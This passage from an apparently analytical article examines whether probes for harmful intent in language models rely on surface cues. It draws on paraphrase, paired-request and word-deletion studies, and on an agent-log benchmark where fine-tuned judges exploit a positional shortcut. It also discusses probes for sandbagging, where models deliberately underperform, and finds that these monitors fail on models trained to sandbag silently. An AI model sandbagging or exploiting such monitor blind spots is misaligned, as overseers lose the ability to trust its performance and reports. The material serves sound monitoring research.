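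However, Wang and colleagues did not also paraphrase the original malicious prompts, which would have distinguished between two kinds of probe. A probe that labels everything in GPT-4o's phrasing as benign would classify all the harmless paraphrases correctly but miss every harmful one. A probe that still flagged harmful paraphrases would be using the content as well as the wording.

Some of the false alarms on the cleaned HarmBench prompts may also come from similarity to particular training prompts instead of a general pattern of malicious instructions. All the accuracies on the cleaned prompts are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be for a set of 200 prompts. The accuracies from the out-of-distribution test, which used all of HarmBench, have the same step size. A held-out fifth would contain only about 40 prompts and give steps of 2.5%. Most of the cleaned prompts were therefore probably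 close copies of prompts labeled "malicious" in the probes' training data.

It would also help to know how many of GPT-4o's rewrites were harmless. Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether the original prompts were harmful, but didn't ask about the rewrites. A "No" from the same model would have confirmed that the harm was gone.

### Alarming words and unfamiliar collections

Wang and colleagues also ran their probes on the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Trigger words are a natural explanation for these false alarms. But many XSTest questions also begin with "How can I" or "How do I", and the cleaned prompts had already shown that the form of a request can set off a probe. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the question about the Python process would separate the two explanations, since the false alarm would disappear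 only if the word was responsible.

The out-of-distribution tests that first made Wang and colleagues suspicious held nothing fixed. The team trained fourteen probes, one for each combination of seven models and two malicious collections, BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions. The benign training prompts always came from Alpaca. On collections not used in training, the probes detected 0% to 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and flagged 4.8% to 20.8% of the benign prompts in Dolly as malicious.

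Nine of the fourteen probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, though it could explain a low catch rate if the new prompts all got lower scores. The probe on Gemma 3 27B trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench prompts, so at that threshold it did worse than chance at telling the two collections apart.

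This is good evidence that the probes had not learned a general concept of harmfulness, but weaker evidence about what they had learned. A probe that reacted only to violent or criminal vocabulary should have flagged more of HarmBench than of Dolly. These probes may have depended on something specific to their training collections, such as how those collections phrase a request.

Wang and colleagues report results for their n-gram Naive Bayes classifier only on the in-distribution test. It might also have flagged the cleaned prompts, because they still contain "How to make a", or it might have stopped flagging them, because they no longer contain "bomb". Without those results, we can't tell whether the probe and the Naive Bayes classifier, which had similar scores, also fail in similar ways.

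### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests probes and text classifiers on the same pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and a similar form but ask for different actions. One might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. There are 450 pairs in four sets, and the main set, Twin-70, has 70.

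He trained the probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each probe's direction is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. The text classifiers were logistic regressions on TF-IDF features, trained on the same 200 requests. Schwarz then tested all of them without retraining, first on other AdvBench requests mixed with harmless XSTest questions, and then on the pairs. These are the AUROCs:

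| Classifier | AdvBench and XSTest | Twin-70 |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on five models | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| TF-IDF on words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| TF-IDF on characters | 0.987 | 0.567 |

On the first test, the probes led the text classifiers by at most 0.023, which many critics would call parity. On the second test, the text classifiers were close to chance and the probes led by 0.13 to 0.33. Within each pair, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of cases, compared with about 59% for classifiers using words and 70% for those using characters. The probes must therefore have been using something that these text classifiers had not learned from the same requests, and the near-equal scores on the first test did not show this.

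The probes still made poor filters. Schwarz had set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests like those in AdvBench. On Twin-70, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners, with the Llama probe flagging 69 of 70. A probe that responds mainly to dangerous topics would behave this way, since both requests in a pair have the same topic.

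A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 doesn't by itself prove that the probe uses topic as a shortcut. Harmless requests about malware are closer to harmful ones than ordinary questions are, so an imperfect detector of harmfulness would also do worse on them. A stronger sign of a shortcut is that, for every model, the middle 80% of scores for the harmless Twin-70 requests lay entirely above the middle 80% for the harmless XSTest questions.

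The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest questions, which usually pair an alarming word with an innocent topic. The harmless requests in Twin-70, by contrast, are about the dangerous topic itself. Because each test is informative only about the cue that it varies or holds fixed, someone who used only XSTest could have concluded that the probes don't use shortcuts, and someone who used only Twin-70 that they flag anything that sounds dangerous.

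Matching the topic doesn't remove every surface cue either. When Schwarz trained text classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others from Twin-70, TF-IDF on words reached an AUROC of 0.955, so the harmful and harmless requests differed in vocabulary in ways a classifier could learn from examples. An automated check with GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, found the same topic in 92.9% of all pairs but a similar request form in only 72.1%.

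Probes trained on the pairs scored even higher, at 0.980 to 0.995, but those scores don't show that the probes read the requested action, because the probes may have learned cues peculiar to the pairs. In a separate analysis, adding predictions from hidden states to text-based predictions did not improve the AUROC for any of three models. The original probes provide a cleaner test because they never saw the pairs in training and so could not have learned those cues.

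### Deleting the cue or deleting the evidence

Another way to change a cue is to delete it. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. It calls such probes "sophisticated keyword counters".

After the deletion, the probes still separated the two classes well, but in the wrong direction. An AUROC of 0.10 means that a probe ranks the malicious prompt above the benign one in only one pair in ten, whereas guessing would do so in about half. Reversing the sign of the probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.90.

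A simple keyword counter can produce this result. Suppose every malicious prompt contains three alarming words and every benign prompt contains one. Counting the words gives an AUROC of 1. If the researcher deletes the alarming words from all prompts, every count is zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5. If the researcher deletes them only from the malicious prompts, the benign prompts have the higher count and the AUROC falls to 0. Deletion can also leave broken sentences in one class, and a probe may give those prompts low scores because the sentences are broken rather than because the alarming words are gone.

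Either way, such a fall shows that the edited words had a large influence on the probe, either directly or through the text left after the edit, but not that they were only surface cues. Without "bomb", "How to make a bomb" is no longer a request for a weapon, so the deletion removes both the cue and the concept. A perfect detector of harmfulness would then stop flagging the prompt, and if this happened throughout the dataset, its AUROC would fall to about 0.5. Removing evidence of harm can therefore explain a fall to chance, but not a strong reversal.

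*The Illusion of Intent* also uses a test that avoids this problem, with contrast pairs that share the same vocabulary but differ in intent. The text still contains evidence of the intent, but single words no longer reveal it. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these pairs. In a small pilot study, probes trained on such pairs were substantially more robust.

Cues are harder to distinguish from evidence when a probe detects a model's own behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studied probes for bias, sycophancy and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Some of the text in these experiments reveals the behaviour, such as system prompt instructions to produce it or reasoning in which the model mentions it. Filtering out this text reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

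A system prompt that tells the model to fail a test is good evidence of sandbagging and may also cause it, so it isn't a surface cue in the same sense as a full stop at the end of a prompt. Using it in a monitor is reasonable, but the monitor may be useless when a model sandbags without such an instruction, which is the case a developer would worry about most.

The study therefore also trained models, known as model organisms, to show bias or sandbagging without putting it into words. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging result is practically chance, so the high score in the unfiltered setting did not carry over to silent sandbagging. This does not show that the probe ignored available information, because a trained-in habit may leave different traces in the hidden states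 from an instruction in the prompt, or none that a linear probe can read.

After deleting words from prompts, a researcher can check how much evidence is left by asking people, or a strong language model, to label the edited prompts. If these labelers can no longer tell which prompts were harmful, the probe's failure isn't evidence of a shortcut. If they still can and the probe can't, the probe relied on the deleted words more than it needed to. Deleting the same number of unimportant words from other copies of the prompts would show how much of the drop in the probe's performance comes from damaged text.

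### A cue that exists and a cue in use

Xu and Gao moved a cue without changing the concept, in a test where judges had to name the faulty step in the log of a failed run. Each ALFAgent log has 30 steps, and the benchmark's creators had injected an error at one of them. The agent continued its run after the injection but recorded no further reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, without using the content of the text, is therefore right in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%).

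Like a hypothesis-only baseline, this rule shows only that the dataset contains a cue. To test whether the judges use it, Xu and Gao had another language model write plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error. The reasoning now continued to the end of the log, so the cue pointed to step 30, but the error did not move.

The results depended on whether the judge had learned from the benchmark's labels:

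| Judge | Accuracy before | Points lost when the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no training on the task | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no training on the task | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7% to 100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7% to 100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The added text could have lowered the judges' scores for reasons unrelated to the cue, so Xu and Gao also tested it on systems that could not have learned to use the cue. A TF-IDF classifier that reads one step at a time, and so has no information about where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0 points. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning lost 4.5. The extra text alone therefore explains at most about 9 of the points that the fine-tuned judges lost. In another control, Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to every step before the error, which left the cue in place, and the two fine-tuned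 judges they tested lost no points.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had originally given 361 correct answers at the step where the reasoning stopped, and none of them moved to step 30. The fine-tuned judges rarely followed the cue to step 30 either. At most 8.4% of each judge's answers moved there, and the judges mostly named other steps late in the log instead. Xu and Gao also measured the loss of accuracy, because counting only the answers that followed the cue would not have shown how much these judges depended on it.

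A probe resembles the fine-tuned judges more than the others because it is also trained on the dataset's labels. This makes Step 4 of the argument from parity more plausible, since training on labels that a cue predicts can teach a system to use the cue. But although the four fine-tuned judges were trained on the same data and had nearly the same accuracy, one lost 31 points when the cue changed and another lost 99. The second depended on the cue about three times as much as the first, which could not be inferred from their original accuracy.

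### From a faulty probe to the model

Moving or replacing a cue can show that a particular probe, trained on particular data, uses a shortcut, but the result may not hold for other probes. Wang and colleagues trained some of their probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, as Schwarz did. Their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest questions, while Schwarz's flagged at most 1.2% and still detected 94% to 98% of held-out harmful AdvBench requests. The two studies used different layers, tokens and thresholds, so it is unclear which choice caused the difference.

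Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same hidden states and 200 requests. On Twin-70, these flagged no more than 21% of the harmless requests, but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. A probe's apparent reliance on topic can therefore depend partly on the fitting method and the threshold.

A probe's training objective can matter even when its training data include many harmless examples. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that monitor conversations about biological and chemical weapons token by token. Earlier probes raised false alarms on technical terms in harmless discussions, despite being trained on many harmless texts from the same fields. The researchers attribute this partly to objectives that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. They instead averaged the scores of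 the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, the new probes caught 35.55% more harmful conversations, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes. The comparison doesn't isolate a single cue, but it shows that changing the objective can improve decisions based on a model's internal states.

For the same reason, a probe's use of a shortcut doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Schwarz fitted another kind of probe on three of the five models, using about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories. Without training on any of the pairs, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on Twin-70, compared with 0.701 to 0.812 for his first probes on the same models. The models' hidden states therefore contained information that distinguished the paired requests, and the first probes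 had largely failed to use it. Finding out whether the models themselves rely on a cue when they answer requires separate tests of their answers, like those by Zhang and colleagues.
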